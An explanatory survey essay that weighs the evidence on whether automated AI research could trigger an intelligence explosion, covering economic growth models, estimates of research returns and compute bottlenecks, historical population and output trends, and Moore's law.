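Chalmers doubts that human brains are near the upper limit of intelligence because it would be surprising if evolution had come close to it so recently. This leaves open how much further AI could go on today's chips. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) are concerned with this sort of finite jump. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a few years, during which governments would have to deal with new weapons of mass destruction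 and with rulers who could use AI to make themselves dictators. Most of what they fear would already have happened even if the jump ended after that century's worth of progress.

### From AI software to the wider economy

Economists have used the same mathematics to study how self-improving AI would affect economic growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) treat AI as the latest stage of automation that began at least 200 years ago. They distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In Type I, growth rates rise without limit but output is finite at every date. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a particular date. In their models, automating all goods production can lead to Type I, and automating all research can lead to Type II.

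Aghion and colleagues' simplest equation for a self-improving technology A is dA/dt = A^(1+φ), where dA/dt is how much A gains per unit of time. The exponent φ (phi) plays the same role as λ − β in the software model. If it is positive, A reaches infinity at time 1/(φA₀^φ), where A₀ is the starting level, and if it is negative, growth slows down. Aghion and colleagues point to evidence that innovation has been getting harder, which would suggest a low value of φ. One reason may be that researchers need ever longer to learn existing knowledge, a problem AI could escape because it can absorb far more knowledge than a person. Another may be that earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries, which AI would not replenish.

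The economists also looked at partial automation, where the result depends on how easily one task can substitute for another. If every task is essential, human labour becomes the scarce input and growth does not explode until machines can do everything. If tasks can replace one another more freely, a Type II explosion follows under some assumptions when machines do only half the tasks in production and half of those in research. The economist Philip Trammell found and fixed an error in the original proof of this second result.

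Even full automation may leave some tasks that hardly improve. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, whereas power plants have become only modestly more efficient, because thermodynamics limits how much of their heat can become work. If an economy needs both, the slow improvement in power plants limits its growth. One of the three, Charles Jones, writes in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026) that he now thinks it distinctly possible that AI will speed up American growth, which has stayed near 2 per cent a year for 150 years. But he expects tasks that improve slowly, or "weak links", to slow the acceleration. He notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but their productivity has not risen by the same factor.

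Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* examines the three feedback loops in AI development. It estimates the chance that each loop could keep progress accelerating by itself at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These figures are judgements rather than measurements. Chip production is the loop most likely to keep accelerating, but it is also the slowest, so it would give people the most time to react.

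The mathematics that this paper promised appeared the next year in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). It models many fields of research at once, in which progress in one field helps the others and a richer economy pays for more research. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns, so a field that could not keep accelerating alone may do so with help from the rest. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Trammell and Korinek were more cautious in their review of the economics of full automation. They found that machines able to build more machines would raise growth dramatically, but that automating research alone might not. Korinek worked on both papers, so the difference comes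 more from what the models include than from their authors' outlook.

### Objections to the growth assumptions, and replies

The fullest criticism of step 3 is by the philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He disputes Chalmers's third premise and the assumption that fast growth would last until machines were several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that such a claim is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence. Fast growth often slows, as it did after a famous 1960 extrapolation had the world's population reaching infinity in 2026.

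He finds the evidence for the proportionality thesis far too weak. Turing's success comes from the first years of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it cannot show that returns would hold up through many rounds of improvement. Using Turing as evidence also confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines. Many of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers. Both criticisms are sound, and Chalmers offered little else in support of the thesis. They leave it unproven but do not show that it is false.

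Thorstad cites the history of research as evidence that returns do fall. Drug companies got more than forty approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and only an enormous rise in spending kept Moore's law going. Thorstad uses the chip figures to criticize a model in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Bostrom assumed that a roughly constant research effort produced the past doublings of computing power. This would mean no diminishing returns (β = 0 in the growth equation), but the chip figures show that the assumption is wrong.

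But runaway feedback is possible despite diminishing returns, as long as r is above 1. An eighteen-fold increase in effort is a little over four doublings. If chip capacity doubled every two years over the same period, it doubled about 21 times, or roughly five times for each doubling of effort. The history that rules out Bostrom's β of zero is therefore compatible with an r far above 1. This figure is for chips, though, and the value for AI software could be quite different.

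Thorstad answers that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance. But as with Ord's example of chess ratings, the answer depends on the scale. Chalmers had already noted that his own argument fails on a logarithmic scale of intelligence. The feedback loop depends on how much research the machines can do rather than on any score for intelligence, and neither transistor counts nor chess ratings measure research capacity.

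The most direct dispute about that quantity took place in the comments on an Effective Altruism Forum post by Kirk-Giannini and Davidson. Their paper, *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), presents a model in reply to Thorstad that treats twice as much effective computing power as twice as many AI researchers. A reader of the post objected that copies of one system all have the same training and ideas. One of the pair responded with the example of a machine that could duplicate Ava, a talented engineer. Her copies could work on different problems and learn different things, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to accept weaker candidates. The reader agreed about the first few copies, but thought that a firm staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots.

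Their disagreement can be represented by adding an exponent, γ (gamma), to the growth equation. If research input grows only as S^γ, runaway growth requires γ × r > 1. With r = 1.2, the feedback fades if γ is below about 0.83, so modest duplication of ideas would be enough to stop runaway growth. With r = 3, γ would have to be below one third.

Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of the steps in an algorithm become instantaneous and the rest stay the same, the algorithm runs at most ten times as fast. Applied to research, this is a good argument against infinite speed but a weaker one against a dangerous speed-up, since work at ten times the present pace would fit a decade of progress into a year. A shortage of computing power for experiments could limit the speed-up to much less than tenfold. In Davidson and colleagues' model, bottlenecks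 do not prevent an explosion if further tasks are automated fast enough.

Defenders of the singularity hypothesis have meanwhile moderated their claims. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, which they consider much easier to defend and almost as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly treats the most extreme takeoffs as highly improbable, but argues that self-improvement could quickly change AI systems in ways that matter for safety. These concessions weaken their case less than they seem to, because even a temporary acceleration can produce a large gain quickly. If r were 3 for the first five doublings and then dropped permanently to 0.8 as the easy discoveries ran out, Thorstad would be right that the acceleration did not last. But the thousandfold gain would still arrive after about 20 months, ten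 months sooner than with a constant r of 1.2.

### What a growth model can show

Growth models are useful for exposing bad inferences. AI could improve itself without causing an explosion, because r may be below 1. An explosion is also possible even if ideas are getting harder to find, since r may still be above 1.

The model's inputs have to be estimated from outside evidence. If researchers estimated r at 1.2 and could be wrong by 0.5 in either direction, their evidence would fit both an explosion and a fade. The dates are no more certain. They scale with the length of the first doubling, so a first doubling of 8 months instead of 4 would move the divergence at r = 1.2 from five years to ten. They are also counted from the day AI does all the research, which the equation does not predict.

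The model also has no term for people's decisions, such as a company halting a training run or a government limiting one. Chalmers thought motivation was the most likely thing to prevent a singularity, ahead of physical limits and diminishing returns. People might choose not to build such machines, or might build ones that are not motivated to create successors.

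## Estimates of research returns and bottlenecks

Economists usually estimate r, the returns to research, by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. This shortcut needs little data, but it is exact only when both have grown at steady rates for a long time.

### Chips and the wider economy

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the standard evidence that research gets harder. It documented the eighteen-fold fall in the productivity of chip research that Thorstad cites. The fall amounts to about 6.8 per cent a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which reported on an earlier version of the paper. The economists found effort rising and productivity falling in every area they studied.

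Their cases nevertheless imply very different values of r. For chips, r is roughly 5 if density doubled every two years. It is about 6 if density has doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, the count given in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a critical comment on the paper. For the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues' central estimate corresponds to an r of about 0.32.

The economy-wide figure is also less certain than it looks. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reanalysed the data behind it, which compare the number of researchers with total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Both series rise so smoothly together that 66 years of data carry about as much information on the separate exponents λ and β as three independent observations would. The reanalysis could not even rule out, at the usual significance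 level, that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. Assuming that researchers do affect productivity still gives an r of about 0.25, but that assumption has to rest on other evidence.

### Returns to software research

Figures for software are more relevant to AI. Erdil and colleagues, who worked at the research organisation Epoch AI, had their best data on Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers test proposed changes on a public platform, so the number of tests per day measures research effort. The researchers took 255 measurements of playing strength from 2013 to 2024 and converted them into savings in computing power. Efficiency had grown by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, so the shortcut gives an r of 2.4.

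They then fitted the whole growth equation, allowing for sudden jumps such as the one in 2020, when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a neural network. The estimate fell to 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. The shortcut's estimate had been about three times too high, which put it above the threshold of 1. The shortcut is inaccurate when λ is small, and for Stockfish λ was only about 0.4. Values slightly above 1 are still possible under the better estimate.

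For four other fields, they had only one average doubling time for efficiency and the number of authors publishing on the subject. A single data point cannot determine all the unknowns in the equation, so they started from a deliberately vague assumption about r, with 90 per cent of the probability between 0.03 and 37.5, and calculated how far the one observation narrowed it.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Median r | 90% range |
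|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. The ranges also understate the uncertainty because they don't account for the possibility that the equation is wrong or that the number of authors is a poor measure of effort.

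Research effort is hard to measure because it is unclear what to count. For chess software, one could count the people working on the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field the narrower count grows much faster, which lowers the estimate of r. Counting people also leaves out growth in the computing power used for experiments, so any progress due to faster chips is wrongly attributed to researchers. Progress may also cause growth in research effort, since people move into fields that already look promising.

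Software efficiency is no easier to measure, because researchers have to infer it from how much less computing a newer program needs for the same result. The estimate depends on the task and its size. A new method may save much computing on large problems and almost none on small ones, and a narrow test may come to require little computing while a broad one requires almost as much as before.

### Forethought's estimate for automated AI research

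None of these fields involves AI systems developing large language models. To account for this difference, the Forethought paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) starts from the computer-vision figure and adjusts it five times.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
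| Developers also improve models after pretraining | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger hardware on which to find easy gains | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

They put a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around the result, which gives a chance of about 60 per cent that r is above 1 when AI takes over the research. The adjustments matter more than the data. In the first adjustment, they multiplied by 2, a figure between the roughly 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. The same chain of steps ends at about 1.0, the threshold, with 1.7 and at about 1.5 with 2.5.

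Davidson and Houlden then simulated what would follow full automation if the stock of chips stayed fixed. They assumed that automation would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8, and that software could improve by a factor of between a million and ten thousand trillion before reaching its limits. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of AI progress in under a year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years' worth. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

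### The limit set by work that is not automated

The simulation begins when AI can do all the research. Until then, the remaining human work limits the pace. Thorstad's arithmetic for algorithms applies here too. If AI makes 80 per cent of the work instant and people do the rest as before, research speeds up at most fivefold. Automating 95 per cent raises the limit to twentyfold, and 99 per cent raises it to a hundredfold. Most of the possible speed-up therefore comes from automating the last few tasks, and a company that has automated nearly everything else may have sped up only modestly.

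A company can raise the limit by moving the people it has freed onto the remaining tasks, if extra people help there. The limit also rises as AI learns to do more of those tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology, which lets a given stock of chips do more AI research and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. In such a model, where each task needs the others, using chips more efficiently is not enough to escape the human limit, because running more copies of a system that cannot choose good research questions does not give it that ability. An explosion also requires the human share to keep shrinking fast enough. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments.

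### Whether researchers can replace computing power

Those shortages could hold back even fully automated research. The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily a company can replace one input with another. Economists define it as the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. The table uses a standard formula that gives researchers and computing power equal weight, with computing power held fixed while the number of researchers is multiplied.

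| σ | Research effort with 100 times the researchers | With 10,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 2 | about 30-fold | about 2,550-fold |

If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and adding AI researchers cannot raise research effort above a ceiling. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and clever researchers can make up for scarce chips, for example by designing better experiments or choosing them more carefully. Davidson and Houlden assume σ is exactly 1.

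*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. A company that wants research as cheaply as possible will buy more computing power per employee when chips become cheaper relative to salaries, and σ measures how strongly it responds. The estimate, from 27 observations that each cover one company in one year, is 2.58, which makes computing power and labour strong substitutes.

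A second estimate assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the best current model, so that progress depends on how many such experiments a company can run rather than on its raw computing power. This gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

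The answers differ because the price of computing power fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. If a unit of computing costs a tenth of what it did, but the leading models need a hundred times as many units, an experiment at that scale costs ten times as much. Companies devoted a growing share of spending to computing throughout. This looks like substitution of computing for researchers if the price is measured per unit of computing, but like an unavoidable need if it is measured per near-frontier experiment and that price rose faster than salaries.

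The plausibility of a software explosion depends on whether σ is above or below 1. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires r to exceed 1. If σ is below 1, each software improvement would have to make the next one easier to find, in which case human researchers could have set off the explosion on their own. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

Their data cannot show which assumption is right. They had no yearly figures for research computing, so they set it at one third of training computing for every company and year, following a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, which they note could make the result badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments took about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and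 development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent. Using the wrong ratio would distort the estimates only if the true ratio changed over the decade. Since the sources disagree this much about a single year, nobody can be confident that it stayed constant.

Other evidence suggests that computing power matters a great deal but is not an absolute limit. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) found that deep-learning research depends notably more on capital, which includes computers, than American science and engineering do in general. Davidson and Houlden cite a survey in which five AI researchers were asked to imagine replacing each human colleague with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. On average, they expected this 900-fold increase in labour to make AI progress only about five times faster. When the same five people estimated each source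 of speed-up separately, the average was 14 times, so their intuitions are not very stable.

### Do better algorithms need bigger experiments?

The two results depend on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that researchers may not need more chips, because better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, however, better algorithms advance the leading model by the same factor as they reduce the compute needed for a given experiment, so a company with fixed chips can still run only as many near-frontier experiments as before. The company can avoid this limit only if AI researchers are better than human ones at predicting large-scale results from small trials.

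There is also evidence that past algorithmic progress relied on growth in computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that improvements in pretraining algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. In the extreme case, the size of training run that a company can afford limits how much better algorithms can help, so progress would eventually stop if the stock of chips stopped growing.

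But developers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they had large computers. If chips had been scarce, they would have looked for algorithms that suit smaller ones, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think rapid self-improvement on fixed hardware may still be possible if research changes direction.

### A test of the feedback in 2026

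Most of the work described so far asks what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine led by an economist at METR, asked in September 2026 whether the feedback was already strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. In their model it is if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

returns to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms

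They set the first number to 1 because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and computing capacity had all been roughly tripling every year, so output grew at the same rate as input. They based the third number on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI produces by combining many tests into a single score for each model. Across past models, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points. They assumed that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same, which gives a value of 6.5 in the units of their formula.

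They had almost no direct evidence on the second number, so they worked out how large it would have to be. One divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, so each extra ECI point would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

The economists compared the figure of 15 per cent per point with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 alongside the company's coding agent. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated their own speed-up at about fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well short of 15. The economists think that the engineers very probably overestimated, and that faster engineers raise total research output by less than their own speed-up, so the true figure may be even lower.

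An average over 16 points can hide a recent change, however. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each of those would have been worth about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think that returns have been rising, and they conclude that self-sustaining acceleration had not yet begun but could begin soon.

The first number is just as open to dispute. One estimate they list has the efficiency of the whole training process improving tenfold a year, not threefold. With the same growth in inputs, the returns to research would then be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7 per cent, below the observed 9 per cent. The calculation could also overstate the returns. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. That suggests that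 the company finds the models valuable, but it also means that research inputs were growing faster than the calculation assumes.

This result is compatible with Forethought's more favourable one, because the feedback could be weak while people still do much of the work and become strong as their share disappears. At 9 per cent per point, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research productivity by slightly less than 50 per cent. Davidson and Houlden's central assumption is that, once AI does all the research, doubling training efficiency is worth as much as quadrupling the number of AI researchers.

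The software feedback loop could also become strong for a while and then fade. If AI improves only some parts of the software, the other parts eventually limit overall progress, and a component that already runs at 50 per cent efficiency can at most double its efficiency. METR found an early sign of this when it set AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements quickly, but their gains roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while the returns to spending on human work held up better. The calculation also leaves out a feedback loop that works in the opposite direction, in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues omitted it mainly for simplicity and because it is slower.

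Better estimates would require data that the companies hold, such as how much computing they spend on AI researchers and how that compares with spending on people and experiments. METR's later assessment of Anthropic found no clear bottleneck there, but measuring σ directly would require an experiment in which a company gave its teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power. As a simpler substitute, Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

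## Long-run records of population, output and computing power

Data on AI research cover little more than a decade, so some researchers have looked for a similar feedback loop in much longer records. If more people produce more ideas, and better ideas support more people, growth should have sped up over the centuries. Extrapolating that trend would then show where growth is heading.

### The population formula of 1960

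Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that animals in a confined space compete, so their growth slows as their numbers rise. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might overcome natural limits better and grow faster. The best fit was:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

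Here N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent is almost 1, the population roughly doubles whenever the remaining time halves. The formula gives an infinite population at 2026.87, or Friday 13 November 2026, which is also von Foerster's birthday, as UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020) points out. The paper was partly a joke, and said that people's great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". The fit was serious, though, with a typical error of 7 per cent and a margin of five and a half years either side of the date.

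| Year | Population from the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% |
| 1993 | 5.5 billion | 5.6 billion | 2.9% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% |

The formula did well for more than thirty years. The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), says it beat most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, the population was still slightly above the formula's prediction. But by 2020 the formula gave over three times the real figure. About 8.3 billion people were alive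 when the predicted date passed.

Population growth had sped up mainly because medicine, hygiene and better food kept more children alive, as Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains. The trend broke because families had fewer children as child deaths fell, and contraception and city life reinforced the change. Von Foerster and his colleagues had argued that stabilising the population would mean cutting the birth rate by about half. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) puts today's rate at slightly less than half that of 1960. The rate fell without the worldwide control mechanism they had proposed.

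They had found it reassuring that the predicted date became more precise as data accumulated. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also stressed that they were extending the record by only 4 per cent, measured in years. Under their formula, however, the population had doubled fewer than five times in the 1,958 years of data and would have to double infinitely many times in the next 69.

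### Economic output over twelve thousand years

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model to explain the population curve. In his model, every person has some chance of making a discovery that everyone can use, and better technology lets the land feed more people, so the population's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. He fitted the model to population estimates going back a million years. He also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age, and found that those with larger initial populations later had faster technological change. Unlike the fit to the population curve, this comparison tests the mechanism, but it covers only a handful of regions, which also differed in climate, crops and animals.

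Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described the same history in 2000 as a series of steps. In his account, the economy grew exponentially within each era, doubling about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Afflictor's *Are We Nearing A Dramatic Moment In Economic History?*, which reposts an article on Hanson's figures, describes them as based on historians' educated guesses. Farming sped growth up by a factor of nearly 280 and industry by a factor of 60. Another step in that range would cut the doubling time to about three weeks to three months. Hanson thought such a change might come within a century, but two past steps are a very small sample for predicting the size or date of the next.

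The most careful statistical version is by David Roodman. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, studied gross world product, the total value of what the world produces in a year. In 1990 dollars it rose from about $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019. Leaving out chance events, his model is:

growth rate of y = s × y^B

Here y is gross world product and s is a constant. Growth is hyperbolic if B is above 0. Roodman added random shocks with lasting effects, like those of the Black Death, and estimated B at about 0.55. Starting from the economy of 2019, output in the fitted model reaches infinity at a median date of 2047, with a 95 per cent confidence range of 16 years either way. Under the model, the chance that output never reaches infinity is 1 in 10^69.

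That last number is misleading because it assumes that the equation is correct and will stay correct. Roodman notes that his calculations leave out uncertainty about the model's structure. He also reports that the model fits badly at both ends of the industrial era. World output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 per cent of the paths he simulated from earlier data, which suggests that the Industrial Revolution was more than a random fluctuation around a smooth trend. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. His smooth curve towards 2047 implies growth of about 6 per cent a year in 2019 and over 8 per cent in 2026, but output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of less than 4 per cent a year.

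Roodman does not expect infinite output, because the time innovations take to spread is enough to prevent it. When he added natural resources that the economy could use up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He takes the infinities as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run, so that output could surge or plunge. If the long-run pattern does continue, he considers AI the most plausible cause of another surge.

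### How much anyone knows about ancient growth

Many of the figures behind these curves are little better than guesses for years before about 1500. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) traces Kremer's numbers for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE to what appears to be a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. Small errors matter because ancient growth was so slow. If the population grew from 200 million in the year 1 to 450 million in 1500, it doubled about every 1,300 years. Starting from 300 million instead would make the doubling time about 2,600 years, and much of the apparent speed-up since prehistory would disappear.

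Garfinkel also examined archaeological data, including radiocarbon dates, which researchers use to estimate population changes. He found very little support for a long-standing hyperbolic trend, and the most reliable data were weak evidence against one. Growth clearly accelerated around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a single transition to faster growth explains this at least as well as a hyperbolic trend does, and gives much less reason to expect a further acceleration.

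Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. He thought removing them should make people less certain, but should not favour the view that growth rose in separate jumps. The data after 1500 are much better, and in his view they fit continuous acceleration far better than a few exponentials joined together. A model with several eras also has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong.

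Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth rises in full proportion to output (B = 1). But any B above 0 leads to infinity at a finite date, so evidence against Kremer's exact version does not rule out a singularity. Roodman agreed that growth may have sped up in episodes and gave significant weight to the possibility that all of them are in the past. Holden Karnofsky had used the accelerating pattern to argue that this century may be the most important in history, but he called the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*.

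Neither side's reading of antiquity explains why growth stopped accelerating in modern times. Slate Star Codex's *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) finds that, for most of history, the time the world economy took to double shrank on a trend that would have reached zero in the early 21st century. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) offers an explanation that fits both the long acceleration and the steady growth of income per person in the leading economies over the past 150 years. For thousands of years, extra output fed more people, who then had more ideas. In modern times, richer societies began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer led to more people.

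AI could restore the link if machines could do the work of people, because a richer economy could build more machines. The historical record is therefore relevant to AI only if machines can do research (step 2) and the feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns (step 3).

### Accelerating returns and Moore's law

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns covers a much longer history. He argues that each stage of evolution or technology provides the tools for the next, so the next comes sooner. Progress in any single technology follows an S-curve, slow at first, then rapid, then levelling off. When one technology approaches its limits, a new one takes over, and the combined curve keeps rising.

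His broadest evidence is a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the computer. It plots how long ago each occurred against the gap before the next, and the points lie close to a straight line running down to the present. The choice of milestones could produce this line by itself. People remember recent events in more detail than remote ones, so a list may contain several inventions from the last century and only one or two events from an entire geological age. The gaps then shrink towards the date the list was made, so a medieval scholar who chose milestones in the same way could have found a singularity in the Middle Ages.

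Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, had compiled many of the milestones that Kurzweil used. In 2002 he fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to 13 sets of them and preferred the S-curve, which implied that the pace of change had already peaked and would decline. He objected that natural growth processes do not stay exponential and that Kurzweil had mistaken the early part of an S-curve for the whole curve. But his fit also implied that the universe was roughly halfway through its lifetime, a conclusion that the disputed milestones support no better than they support a singularity.

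The general point about S-curves is sound, and they are hard to recognise early. When a standard S-curve reaches 1 per cent of its ceiling, it is only 1 per cent below its initial exponential, and at 7 per cent of the ceiling it is 7 per cent below. If the data had the same scatter as von Foerster's, the ceiling would be hard to detect until the exponential was less than four doublings from reaching it. Kurzweil can answer that a new technology will start another S-curve, but that is not guaranteed just because earlier technologies did so.

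Computing provides better evidence because people can measure it. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he predicted that the pace would slow to a doubling every two years. Chips kept roughly to that pace for decades, though this took rapidly rising research effort. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) uses a wider measure, the cost of a standard calculation, and reports that it fell at an average rate of 53 per cent a year from 1940 to 2012. That record spans several kinds of hardware, so it supports Kurzweil's claim that new technologies have taken over from old ones.

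But a steady fall in cost is only exponential, and Kurzweil also claimed that doubling times were shrinking. In a 2001 essay he wrote that computing power per dollar had doubled every three years early in the 20th century, every two years in the 1950s and 1960s, and every year by the time he was writing. The one-year doubling time did not last. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI examined 470 graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, released between 2006 and 2021, and found that computing power per dollar had doubled about every two and a half years. Their figure is for general-purpose arithmetic, and chips designed for the less precise arithmetic of neural networks have improved faster. Even so, computing hardware has overall shown very long exponential growth rather than sustained acceleration.

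### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Cheaper computing does not necessarily make the whole economy grow faster. While the cost of calculation fell sharply, American productivity rose by an average of only 1.3 per cent a year. The economist William Nordhaus argued that growth will accelerate only if information can easily replace other goods and inputs, because otherwise those goods and inputs limit growth.

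He derived signs that should appear as an economy approaches a singularity, which he defined as growth above 20 per cent a year. He then looked for these signs in American data up to about 2014.

| What should happen near a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on goods whose prices fall fastest | That share fell slightly | Negative |
| Productivity growth accelerates | It was slightly slower after 1990 | Negative |
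| Capital takes a growing share of income, tending towards 100% | It gained nearly half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Positive |
| Prices of capital goods fall ever faster relative to wages | The yearly fall slowed from 1.5% in the 1990s to 0.5% after 2000 | Negative |
| The capital stock grows much faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a growing share of all capital | Software, research and other intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
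| Wages grow faster | Their growth slowed after 2000 | Negative |

Two of the seven tests pointed towards a singularity. Nordhaus projected those two trends forward and estimated that it was about a century or more away in both cases, so he concluded that the singularity was not near.

His tests are good evidence that the American economy was not accelerating before 2015, but his projected dates are much weaker. He extended the capital share in a straight line, although a singularity would make it curve upwards. In his simulation of an economy approaching a singularity, growth becomes explosive only after about 70 years, so early measurements would have shown little. The tests also measure finished economic effects, and AI could transform research inside a few companies before national statistics showed much change.

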